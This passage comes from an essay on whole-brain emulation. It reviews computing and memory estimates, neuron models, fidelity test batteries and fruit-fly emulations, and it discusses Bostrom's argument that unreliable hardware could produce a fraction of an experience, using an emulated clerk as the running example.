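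### Estimates that have changed

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues recalculated the computing power needed for two kinds of model. The simpler one treats each neuron as a unit that fires or stays silent. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five separately modelled compartments, each with its own ion channels. They estimate that a human emulation of the more detailed kind would need a cluster similar to xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 chips could in theory perform about 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. That is a hundredth of the 2008 figure for level 5.

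Much of the difference comes from the number of compartments. The 2008 estimate assumed 10¹⁵, or about 10,000 per neuron, 2,000 times as many as Zanichelli and colleagues use. Neither figure comes from a measurement of what a mind needs. Zanichelli and colleagues think two to five compartments capture the important interactions within a neuron in many situations, but say that highly detailed models might need hundreds.

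Both models leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and neuromodulators such as dopamine, which change how whole populations of neurons respond. They also leave out the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories, so neither emulation could form any. That might be acceptable to a firm that deletes each copy of its emulated clerk at the end of the day.

Of Sandberg and Bostrom's two forecasts of computer prices, the slower was much closer. They expected a billion dollars to buy enough processing power for level 4 by about 2008 if supercomputer trends continued, or by about 2023 at the slower rate of ordinary computers. The El Capitan supercomputer, which performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, had reached that level by 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million.

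### The price of a neuron

One of the simplest models that produces spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons send each other, is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has one changing quantity, the voltage V, which follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI

Here I is the incoming current, R is the cell's electrical resistance, V₀ is the resting voltage and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. When V crosses a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V.

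The Hodgkin–Huxley model, based on experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre, calculates how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes. It tracks at least four quantities and reproduces the shape of each spike as well as its timing.

Zanichelli and colleagues compare how much computation these models need, drawing on a 2004 survey by Eugene Izhikevich and a 2014 study by Skocik and Long. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time, and a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes between a few hundred and well over a thousand. Izhikevich's model, which has two variables and four parameters, takes 10 to 40 operations if run coarsely but can take hundreds or thousands for accurate results.

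Many real neurons fire in bursts or change their threshold, but the simplest model can do neither. Izhikevich's model can reproduce bursts and many other firing patterns. Neither model has ion channels, so both lack the sodium channels that local anaesthetics block. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron has these channels, but the modeller must divide it into several compartments, rather than treat it as a single point, to show how signals interact along the neuron's branches.

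Simplifying the neuron model may not save much computation, because synapses often account for most of it. Suppose that each neuron receives input from 10,000 synapses, as in the 2008 estimates, and that each synapse takes one operation per millisecond. With Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, at 1,200 operations each, the total is 11,200 operations per neuron per millisecond. With the simplest integrate-and-fire neurons, at 4 operations each, it is 10,004. Cutting the neuron model's computation by a factor of 300 therefore reduces the emulation's total by only 11 per cent.

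Event-driven software, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, would change this result. If each input fires once a second, only ten of the 10,000 are active in an average millisecond. The totals fall to 1,210 operations with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and 14 with the simplest ones, so simplifying the neurons now reduces computation by a factor of 86. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to reduce computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, though by less in a densely connected brain where many neurons fire at once. Few current tools support these methods. If the methods spread, firms will have a much stronger reason to remove ion channels than they would today.

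### When memory sets the bill

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom considered processing power a more serious obstacle than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory the more serious obstacle, because processors have improved much faster than the hardware that supplies them with data. Every two years, processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the capacity of the links between chips by a factor of 1.4. El Capitan has 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times its memory.

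Memory determines the cost when a model is too big to fit on the chips that could do its arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern graphics processor can provide. But it also takes one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest processor in their comparison holds 288 gigabytes, so the owner would have to buy four to seven processors to store the model. By the 2008 figures, El Capitan has enough processing power for one human mind at level 4 but only two-thirds of the memory.

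Even if the model fits, the chips may spend most of their time waiting for data. Asimov Press estimates that a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors, which would mostly be moving data. To update an integrate-and-fire neuron, the computer has to fetch its voltage from memory and may then do only a few operations on it. If fetching is the slow part, using a simpler equation saves almost no time.

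An owner in this position saves more by storing less about each synapse. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that small savings per synapse add up across a brain. Computers normally store a number in 64 bits, but some brain models use 8 bits and a few use only one. With 10¹⁵ synapses, removing one byte from each saves 1,000 terabytes, an eighth of the memory at level 4. The owner could also give each neuron fewer synapses than a real one has, as the Fudan researchers did in their human-scale simulation.

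Specialised chips encourage the same kind of saving. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes simulating the wiring of a fruit fly's brain on Intel's brain-inspired hardware. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a 166,700-neuron fly model on one reprogrammable chip. One of the two techniques named in its full title compresses neurons' states by storing them as shared codewords.

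Many neuroscientists think the brain stores memories in its synapses. A firm that cuts synaptic detail to save money could therefore erase some of the clerk's memories, and it would notice only if the losses affected her work. Linssen and Koene raise a similar worry about scanning, where an emulation might wake up with amnesia if the software that traces neurons misses some connections.

### Noise, chaos and analogue signals

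Sandberg and Bostrom accept much of the objection that no digital model can follow a real brain, however detailed the model is. Neurons are noisy and their voltages vary continuously, while a computer has to round every number. They note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so small errors can grow, as Tim Lee warned when he compared brains to the weather. They also cite evidence that stimulating individual neurons can influence sensory decisions, so small disturbances sometimes affect behaviour.

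They reply that an emulation doesn't have to follow the exact path the original brain would have. Meaningful states develop in the brain despite its noise. If the model's errors are smaller than that noise, its behaviour is indistinguishable in practice from something the original brain might have done. The same reasoning applies to analogue signals. Voltage differences much smaller than a neuron's constant noise can't reliably affect what the neuron does, and a number with enough bits can record the larger ones. Analogue hardware wouldn't avoid the problem because, as Linssen and Koene observe, it has its own electrical noise and uneven components.

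This works well against random rounding errors, but the errors from a simplified model may all point in the same direction. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs and the model gets each one wrong by 0.01. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 1, because the total error grows with the square root of the number of inputs. If every error has the same sign, the total is wrong by 100. So errors that are smaller than the noise at each synapse can still add up to an error far too large for the neuron.

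Simulations can produce errors of this kind. Linssen and Koene describe how time steps that are too long make simulated neurons fire together when they shouldn't, an effect that disappears as the steps get shorter. An engineer would have to check for such patterns as well as compare average error with average noise. The reply also concerns only what a brain does. Greater precision would not answer the philosophical objection that experience depends on the continuous physical process itself.

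### Tests that could set a stopping point

Linssen and Koene work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which supports research on brain emulation. They assume that emulation will succeed and ask how to choose among thousands of possible versions. They propose a large battery of tests and define fidelity as how closely the emulation's results match the original person's. By this definition, an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too, even if this lowers its scores, although an employer would presumably prefer a version without it.

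Some of their tests examine the simulated network directly, measuring how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes are distributed, which neurons fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. The rest are standard psychological tests. In the Stroop test, the subject sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to name the ink colour. Others cover planning, language, movement, social understanding and memories that only the original person would have. Researchers have already made one such comparison on a smaller scale, testing the visual acuity of a detailed model of the primary visual cortex against that of a simplified version.

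Linssen and Koene suggest choosing the highest-fidelity model a given budget allows. An employer would more likely set a minimum standard and look for the cheapest model that meets it. Sandberg and Bostrom describe finding where a simplification starts to matter by building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and seeing how far a simpler one can depart from it before anyone notices an effect.

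The engineer who tested each simplification of the clerk on last month's insurance claims could use this battery instead. She would first run the detailed version through it several times to learn how much its scores vary by chance, and she would stop simplifying once a simpler version's scores differ from the detailed version's by more than that. Each further simplification tends to save less than the last. Doubling the time step saves about half of the original computation, doubling it again saves another quarter, and the next doubling saves another eighth. She would also have to test the simplifications together, because Linssen and Koene warn that effects too subtle to notice individually may interact strongly.

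They support this warning with evidence from genetics. Hundreds of genetic variants are associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect. One variant affects working memory by altering an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. A lower-fidelity model might not have to simulate the enzyme, however. It could build the enzyme's usual effect into a fixed setting, which would be wrong only when the real effect changes.

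Linssen and Koene don't set passing scores. They write that it isn't clear which scores are adequate, which tests are necessary or which are missing, and they expect different people and companies to choose differently. They consider even the full battery of tests necessary but not sufficient.

Some of the gaps in the test battery concern timing. The paper suggests giving the tests straight after the upload, before the shock of a new existence changes the person's goals and personality. It also warns that running an emulation at low fidelity for a long time could damage it, and that cheap emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature. A test on the first day would miss a disorder that takes a year to develop.

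The battery has a larger gap in testing experience. Its tests from consciousness research are functional, such as checking whether the subject understands scenes from a film, and its questionnaires about mystical experiences rely on self-report. Linssen and Koene list no test of how bad a pain is or how much of it there is, and they acknowledge that there is no agreement on which mental capacities give an emulation moral status.

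### Worms, fish and flies

Researchers have begun to run whole-brain models of animals whose wiring is fully or mostly mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues scored the published models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all ten.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons. Recent simulations connect a model of its nervous system to a simulated body and environment, and reproduce basic behaviours. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of large brain simulations, describes a leading example as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital copy of the whole nervous system. It is also hard to check a model's neural activity against a real worm's, because the best recordings capture about half of the neurons in a worm that is held still and less than a third in one that moves freely, according to Asimov Press.

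Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the larval zebrafish based on partial wiring diagrams accurately predict activity in a circuit that controls eye movements, and that models with simulated bodies reproduce the fish's response to moving scenery. ZAPBench is a standard test for predicting activity across the whole brain. A model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity and predicts the next 30, and its score is the average error over more than 70,000 neurons. The recordings contain one measurement per second, while a spike lasts about a millisecond, so a model could score well without predicting any individual spike correctly.

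The most ambitious work is on the fruit fly. In 2024 a group led by Philip Shiu published a model of the fly's brain with about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections, treating each neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. When the researchers sent a simulated sugar signal to the taste neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The model also reproduced part of the grooming response. The team compared its activity with recordings from real flies, and Asimov Press describes the match as reasonable. Most of the simulated brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model couldn't fly, socialise or learn.

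The researchers adjusted one free number, the strength of a synapse, until sugar activated the proboscis neuron. Because they tuned the model to produce the feeding response, it is weaker evidence than the grooming response. Still, they tuned only one number for the whole brain, and the results held up when they changed it by 30 per cent.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* notes that the brain was based on Shiu's published model and that the company hadn't released the new part, the link to the body. Shiu owns shares in Eon and co-wrote the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes the link as a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in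 the virtual world become currents in the fly's sensory neurons, and the software reads a few output neurons that control turning, forward speed and feeding.

Eon's simulated fly walks, feeds and grooms itself, but its brain doesn't compute every movement. The original scan didn't include the body, so the company couldn't trace the real motor neurons and instead linked the brain's signals to movement patterns in the body model. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports this and the company's claim that it reproduced behaviour with 91 per cent accuracy, but doesn't explain which behaviours the company counted or how it scored them. The model's synapses never change, so the fly can't form long-term memories.

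A wiring diagram that includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, lets researchers model more of the path from brain to muscle. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) applies Shiu's equations to such a diagram without retuning them. It also leaves known errors in the network uncorrected. The network includes 6,404 items that aren't neurons, mostly glia, though these produce only 0.003 per cent of the spikes. Its Kenyon cells have about 37 outgoing connections each, compared with about 200 in an earlier map.

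The model's behaviour survives these errors, which supports the view that accurate wiring matters more than realistic neurons, at least for simple behaviour. But flies use Kenyon cells to learn smells, so a model that doesn't learn could lose most of the Kenyon cells' connections without any visible change in its reflexes. Similarly, an emulated clerk could lose abilities its job doesn't use without any visible change in its work.

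*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into the structure of a controller for a simulated body. If such a controller is also trained, its success is harder to interpret, because training can make up for details the model lacks. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found a clear example among the virtual flies that spread on social media that September. The creator of a fly that appeared to play a rhythm game admitted that the fly was overtrained on a single song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Mineault concluded that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement.

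### Why a good match says little about experience

The fly models show that very crude neurons, connected in nearly the right way, can produce some of an animal's reflexes. This somewhat supports the idea that a firm could discard a lot of detail and still get useful output. We can't infer how much detail an emulated human worker could lose, because no model has yet reproduced a fly's full range of behaviour, let alone months of learning on the job. Researchers can compare a simplified fly with recordings and films of real flies, but they have no fully detailed fly emulation from which to remove one detail at a time and see what changes.

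All the tests measure either behaviour or neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposed "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal would pass by behaving just like a real one, whatever was happening inside it. A simplified fly that had lost its capacity for distress could pass, and so could one that was in distress but couldn't show it. Tests of neural activity, such as ZAPBench, reveal more about what happens inside a model, but we would need a theory of which activity matters before we could draw conclusions about experience from a prediction error.

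Nobody knows whether a real fly feels anything, so there is also no agreed baseline for judging virtual ones. Some viewers worried that the virtual flies were being tortured. Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. He may well be right, but the flaws he found in the demonstrations are failures to reproduce behaviour. Fixing them would improve the virtual fly without settling whether it could suffer.

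## Thought experiments: can unreliable hardware produce a fraction of an experience?

No existing test can measure how much distress an emulated clerk has, so the case for dilution rests on argument. The main argument is Bostrom's, and it concerns unreliable hardware rather than missing detail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Two brains in identical painful states have two pains between them, so making an exact copy of a brain in pain creates more pain.
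2. A computer produces an experience only if it implements the right program, and for that its parts must follow the program's rules with some reliability. Passing through the right states by pure luck isn't enough.
3. Reliability comes in degrees, and it would be arbitrary to pick one exact degree at which a whole experience vanishes.
4. When a computer with moderately unreliable parts happens to get every step right, its experience feels just as it would on perfect hardware, and no part of it is missing.

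On this argument, a computer with unreliable hardware has the complete experience but less of it, so the quantity of experience can be a fraction. If this is right, a firm that ran its digital clerk on unreliable chips could reduce the amount of distress the clerk has without anyone, including the clerk, noticing.

### Does copying a pain add a pain?

Bostrom calls the first premise Duplication and the opposite view, that two identical brains share a single experience, Unification. He objects that Unification implies that copying a tortured brain does no harm, which is morally odd. He also argues that the universe is quite likely infinite, and that in an infinite universe chance processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, every possible pain would already exist, and nothing anyone did, including torture, could add to it.

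He also argues that Unification would weaken our reasons for trusting measurements. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers measure the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 kelvin, although its true temperature is about 2.7. We can trust our own reading of 2.7 because vastly more observers read 2.7 than 3.1. But if identical experiences count only once, we lose this reason, because there are presumably as many distinct possible experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7.

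Both arguments infer a fact about experience from the unwelcome results of denying it, which would be an odd way to settle most factual questions. Bostrom defends this by suggesting that the meaning of Duplication may partly consist in its consequences for ethics and evidence. This is reasonable, but it changes what his later fractions mean. A pain of 0.3 units would be, at least in part, a pain that we have 0.3 times as much reason to prevent as a pain of one unit.

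Bostrom could find only one explicit view on the question in the literature. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff favoured Unification. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals. A surgeon swaps a small part of one for the matching part of the other, and continues until the brains have exchanged all their matter. If you were one of these brains at the start, there was no moment at which you crossed the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along, and uses this to support the claim that all conscious life contains only one person.

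Bostrom replies that at every moment of the operation there are two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience. There are two experiences whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their matter. This seems to answer Zuboff, whose puzzle is about which brain is you, not how much experience there is.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a less exotic argument for the same practical conclusion, the "Ignore-Copies" view. On this view, the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined, so it can't matter morally. This is harder to dismiss, because physical copies are difficult to count.

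The dispute would matter little for most working emulations. If a thousand copies of the clerk each process different claims, they are soon in different states, and even a supporter of Unification would count a thousand experiences. The dispute matters when a firm deliberately keeps copies identical, usually to catch errors.

### When one computer becomes two

Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind and its virtual surroundings, and asks when a second experience begins. We first draw an imaginary plane lengthwise through every wire, gate and memory cell, then insert a thin sheet of insulation along that plane, and finally pull the halves far apart. This leaves two computers running the same program.

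Inserting the insulation must be the step that creates the second mind, because the imaginary plane changes nothing physical and the halves already worked independently before they were moved apart. Without the insulation, current that is blocked in the upper half of a wire can flow through the lower half instead. With it, each half has its own dispositions, so it would respond in its own way to its own inputs. Bostrom takes this idea from Colin Klein, who holds that whether a machine implements a program depends on the dispositions of its parts.

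One test for whether spare hardware adds experience is whether the duplicated part would produce an experience on its own. Suppose an engineer builds a computer that runs a mind, with two of every gate, but joins each pair's outputs before they reach the next pair. Bostrom thinks there is only one experience, because the halves are independent for just one step at a time, and a single gate's work is far too simple to produce an experience. If the engineer lengthens the separate stretches, at some point one of them will be large enough, and last long enough, that it would have produced an experience alone. That fragment of the mind then exists twice. Each copy counts fully, so there is not yet a fractional quantity of experience.

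Fractions of an experience come up when the insulating sheet lets each signal through with some probability, because the halves of the machine are then neither fully joined nor fully separate. Bostrom notes that a single computer with unreliable parts raises the same difficulty, even for someone who rejects Duplication. He does use Duplication, though, to explain what a smaller quantity of pain would mean.

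### Three kinds of lucky run

Bostrom's argument uses a probabilistic AND gate. An AND gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and this one gives the right output with probability 0.99, whatever the inputs. In rare runs, every such gate in a computer will happen to give the right output. Bostrom distinguishes three ways a run might be lucky.

Each gate in the computer has a perfectly reliable core that a chance device sometimes switches off. In an intact run, the device switches none of them off. Bostrom judges that the computer implements the program in such a run, because all the necessary dispositions are present and operating.

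In an accidental run, the device switches off some of the cores, and the random outputs that replace theirs happen to be correct. He judges that the computer then only mimics the program. Accidental runs would be much more common than intact ones. His gate follows its rule 95 per cent of the time. If it flips a fair coin the rest of the time, about 8 per cent of runs over 100 gates give the right output at every gate, but only 0.6 per cent do so without any failure.

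His verdict on accidental runs seems too strict if a single failure is enough to rule out experience. One switched-off gate among billions would then make a conscious run unconscious, and he rejects that kind of abrupt change elsewhere. He could avoid this by allowing the stretches of computation without failures to produce their own parts of the experience, as he does when only part of a computer is duplicated.

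In a probabilistic run, each gate has an inherent 0.99 probability of being right, with no hidden mechanism underneath, and this time all of them were right. None of the gates' dispositions was switched off, but they were never quite the ones the program calls for. Bostrom's argument for fractions of an experience depends on this case.

He imagines a series of computers, each making a lucky run of the same program. The first has perfect gates, and each later one has slightly less reliable gates, until the last has gates whose outputs don't depend on their inputs. The first computer implements the program and the last doesn't, so the experience must disappear somewhere between them.

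Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly along a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, so that a computer might contain 0.85 of a mind. The experience can't disappear piece by piece, because all the gates in any one computer are equally unreliable, so there is no reason for the clerk's worry to survive while her boredom disappears. It is also implausible that the experience disappears all at once, with gates of reliability 0.8731 producing all of it and gates of reliability 0.8730 producing none. If a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, there is less pain in the same sense as when one person has a pain that two people had before. The experience feels the same throughout, whereas in Chalmers's "fading qualia" thought experiment colours might grow dim.

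The weakest step is the claim that the felt quality stays the same. Bostrom lets the gates' dispositions affect how much experience there is, but not how it feels. If what a gate would have done with other inputs matters to whether there is any pain, it might also matter to what the pain is like. We can't settle this from the clerk's reports, because on a lucky run every output matches the perfect computer's. Bostrom has described a coherent possibility, but he hasn't ruled out that unreliable gates change the feeling in a way nobody can report.

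### How large is the fraction?

Bostrom gives no formula and offers 0.85 only as an illustration. A gate that ignores its inputs and flips a coin is still right half the time, so a reliability of 0.5 should correspond to no experience and a reliability of 1 to a full one. If we draw a straight line between these points, a lucky run on gates of reliability 0.99 contains 0.98 of an experience.

We could instead measure the probability that the whole run goes right. For a run of 1,000 gates, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. This measure also changes smoothly with the reliability of the gates, so it fits the argument as well as the straight line does. But it implies that the same lucky run contains almost no experience.

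However, the whole-run measure has the odd implication that the clerk's distress in the morning would shrink if her emulation went on working in the afternoon, although nothing about the morning had changed. Longer runs are less probable, and a run of 2,000 gates has a probability of about two in a billion. A measure based on the reliability of each step avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it. It also makes dilution small until the hardware is very bad. On the straight-line measure, a firm could halve the clerk's distress only by using gates that were wrong a quarter of the time, and only if none of them actually made a mistake.

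### Why a business would correct the errors

A firm with claims to process can't wait, as an experimenter could, for a run in which every unreliable gate happens to work. With gates of reliability 0.99, it would get 1,000 correct steps in a row about once in 23,000 attempts. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation that tracks the firing of single neurons needs 10¹⁸ operations for each second of experience. So the firm will either buy better gates or correct the errors of bad ones.

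A simple method of correction is to build three copies of each gate and add a voter, which outputs whatever at least two of the copies output. If the copies fail independently and the voter is perfect, the trio is wrong only when two or three copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

So if three gates are each wrong once in 100 uses, the trio is wrong about three times in 10,000. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups.

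| Copies of each gate | Chance that a corrected gate is wrong | Chance that 1,000 corrected gates are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.9997 |

If each of the 10¹⁸ operations took only one gate, the firm would need 25 copies of every gate to expect less than one error per second. It would also need very reliable voters, because a voter that was wrong 1 per cent of the time would make a group of three gates slightly worse than a single gate. Very unreliable hardware is therefore unlikely to save money unless it costs a small fraction of the price of good hardware.

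Suppose the firm uses trios anyway. The quantity of the clerk's experience might depend on the reliability of the individual gates, which is still only 99 per cent, or on that of the trios, which is 99.97 per cent. If it depends on the gates, the firm gets nearly error-free work from a clerk whose distress remains diluted.

It makes more sense to count the trios as components than to count their parts. When the clerk's program calls for an AND, the piece of the machine that corresponds to this step is the whole trio with its voter. Bostrom treats a pair of partly separated components as one "meta-component" with a disposition of its own. Counting the smallest parts would also leave nowhere to stop. An ordinary gate works because the random motions of a great many electrons average out, and nobody concludes from this that ordinary computers fail to run their programs. On the straight-line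 measure, a clerk running on trios would have about 0.9994 of an experience at any step, a loss too small to matter.

Human brains are also a problem for the idea that unreliable hardware produces a fraction of an experience. Neurons are noisy, so if noisy parts were enough to dilute experience, every human pain would already be diluted. If someone accepted this and treated the human amount as one unit, then moving a mind from a brain to more reliable hardware would give it more than one unit of experience and make its pains count for more.

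Error correction by majority vote might even increase the amount of experience, depending on where in the computation the vote happens. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Aaronson imagines a computer that simulates your brain three times and takes a majority vote. He asks whether this would create three copies of your consciousness, and whether the redundancy in your own brain already creates several of you. By Bostrom's test, voting after every gate adds no minds, because the copies never run separately for more than one step. But three complete runs compared only at the end are separate minds, so if the clerk is in distress, that distress occurs three times.

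The quality of the hardware would affect which method a firm chose. With gates of reliability 0.99, voting only at the end of a 1,000-gate run is useless, because at least two of the three runs would be right only about six times in a billion. The firm has to vote often, so it gets one mind. If its hardware almost never fails, it can run the clerk's day three times and compare the finished claims. The more reliable machine might therefore contain three times as much distress, a far larger effect than any dilution that 0.99 gates could cause. A supporter of Unification, however, would count only one instance of distress while the three runs remained identical.

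A firm might also correct only the errors that affect the work. Suppose that some of the clerk's distress depends on gates that have no influence on her claims. The firm leaves those gates uncorrected, and they go wrong about once in a hundred uses. The clerk's states now differ from the ones the program specifies, so this isn't a lucky run and Bostrom's argument doesn't cover it. Her distress might change in character or stop, and there is no particular reason to expect the same feeling in a smaller quantity.

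An emulation whose errors are small enough to be hidden by the noise in a real brain may still implement a coarser version of the program very reliably. If the clerk's experience depends on this coarser program, there is almost no dilution. If it depends on the finer steps, those steps have gone wrong, so again this isn't a case of hardware getting them right by luck. Dilution on Bostrom's account requires hardware that is likely to fail but doesn't, so it poorly describes any worker that someone would pay to run.

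### A fraction, or no definite number?

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, agree with Bostrom that the number of conscious minds need not be a whole number. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that belong together, such as the warmth of a cup of tea, the taste of the cake in it and the memory the taste brings back. They then consider a gradual change from something without a brain to something with one, such as an embryo developing into a newborn. Unless everything is conscious or nothing is, either a subject appears suddenly at some exact point or there are cases in between having a subject and having none.

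They reject the sudden appearance for much the same reason as Bostrom. Even water, which freezes at a definite temperature, passes through intermediate states if we look closely enough. They acknowledge that one theory, integrated information theory, does draw sharp lines. It identifies consciousness with a particular kind of causal structure and always gives a whole number of subjects. They find this implausible, because a tiny change in structure could then change the number enormously. This objection counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, so the third premise of Bostrom's argument is plausible but not certain.

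But an in-between case may not correspond to an exact fraction. Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish an intermediate number of subjects, such as exactly 0.3589, from an indeterminate number, where it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is a subject. They argue only that one or the other must be possible. They doubt that anything could make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction, but say they have never seen a well-developed argument against fractions from a scientific view of the mind.

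Their example concerns global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough. Suppose we knew that a workspace of size 1,000 produced no subject and one of size 2,000 produced exactly one. We could assign numbers to the sizes in between, but the two known cases wouldn't determine whether the number of subjects rose in a straight line, along an S-shaped curve or in some other way. Bostrom's gates have the same problem, since more than one measure fits his argument.

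Bostrom anticipates this reply. If our present concept of a mind leaves it indeterminate whether a computer implements a program, he suggests that we adopt a more precise concept that allows fractions, which would let us state truths the old one couldn't express. He thinks future technology might make such a concept ethically important. The proposal is sensible, but it makes fractions of pain a way we choose to describe pain rather than something we discover about it. We would still need a reason to choose one scale over another, and the physics of the gates doesn't give us one.

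The two accounts also disagree about what the middle cases are like. Many people object that they can't imagine half a subject. They argue that if the taste of the cake and the warmth of the tea disappear and the memory fades to a faint glow, what remains is still a whole experience until there is nothing left. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine a borderline subject is contradictory, because there is no definite way it feels to be one. Bostrom, by contrast, believes that 0.3 units of pain feel exactly like 1 unit. Someone persuaded by Schwitzgebel and Nelson's reply therefore has a reason to doubt Bostrom's fractions, since a clerk on the border of consciousness wouldn't definitely have the original distress in any quantity.

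*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) develops an account of this borderline kind for brains whose neurons are being replaced with silicon, and it also applies to unreliable gates. A vague word such as "tall" can be made exact by drawing a line in any of many acceptable places, and we can call a sentence truer the more of these lines make it true. As the gates get worse, it becomes less and less true that the clerk's emulation has her distress, while it remains definitely true that the emulation has no other experience. This avoids a sharp cut-off without giving the distress a quantity. So even if the first three premises of Bostrom's argument are correct, we don't have to accept fractions of an experience.

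In a footnote, Mogensen also objects to Bostrom directly. If an experience keeps the same felt quality however far its quantity falls, then either the final silicon brain is still conscious or the experience vanishes at full quality in the last step. Chalmers raises a similar difficulty about complexity. Suppose a visual experience contains a million bits of information. As its quantity shrinks, either the number of bits also falls, so the quality changes after all, or the number stays at a million and then drops to zero in one step.

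These objections have less force against unreliable gates. Reliability can decrease in steps as small as we like, so the quantity of experience can fall to 0.01, then to 0.0001, and approach zero without a jump. The quality disappears only at zero, when the quantity is already tiny. Similarly, when a publisher destroys the copies of a book one by one, each remaining copy contains the same information, which is lost only with the last copy. The comparison fails below one copy, though, because half a book is missing pages, while half an experience is supposed to be complete in quality. Bostrom's fractions are therefore consistent but unlike anything familiar.

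### The slicing problem

The slicing problem, a thought experiment from 2022, uses a scenario much like Bostrom's copper wires to challenge computational theories of consciousness. It begins with a computer that runs on water, in which a stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into the output pipe, while a single stream misses it and runs down a drain. With enough gates, such a computer can run any program, including one that would make it conscious.

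Every pipe and gate has a thin slot along its length. Pressing a button slides rigid sheets into the slots, which divide each stream in two without stopping the flow. This creates two complete computers, each running the original program on half the water. If someone adds dye to one, the other stays clear. Pressing the button again pulls the sheets out and merges the streams.

Under Duplication, one press doubles the amount of experience, and the next press halves it. With more sheets, the owner could multiply it further without adding any water. Under Unification, the two computers share one experience until something makes them differ. Then either a trivial difference adds an entire second mind, or the second mind appears gradually, with no clear boundary between the two. Unification would also give an employer a bizarre way to reduce suffering. If three clerks were in slightly different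 states of distress, the employer could adjust them until their states matched exactly, leaving one experience of distress instead of three.

The slicing problem shows that computational theories have strange implications, but it isn't clear that these are false. The sheets make a physical difference because they turn one system into two that can respond separately. We also have no independent evidence that the amount of experience must depend on the amount of matter. Two small chips can do as many sums as two large ones, so if experience depends on computation, we should expect them to produce as much experience too. The case is uncomfortable mainly because it makes creating a mind so easy, but cheap copying of emulations would also make it easy.

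Someone who can't accept these results could adopt a theory on which consciousness depends on the energy and shape of a physical field, such as the brain's electrical field. Slicing a conscious system in two would then produce two smaller amounts of consciousness, not double the total. Such theories are speculative and still lack a worked-out measure. But if one were true, experience could also be diluted without any element of chance. A firm that moved its clerk to smaller chips using less energy might reduce the amount of her experience even though every step of her program stayed the same. It might also make the experience less intense, which would be a change in quality.

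Aaronson explores another physical condition, without claiming to know that it is correct. A conscious system may have to keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records, in a way that no outsider could copy or predict exactly. Digital computers don't meet this condition, because an outsider can predict what they will do from an exact description of their 0s and 1s, apart from noise that can be described statistically. Error correction further reduces the influence of microscopic events. On this view, a digital clerk would have no experience at all, so a firm could not restore a diluted experience by making its hardware more reliable.

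## Philosophical arguments: what a simplified brain model would feel, if anything

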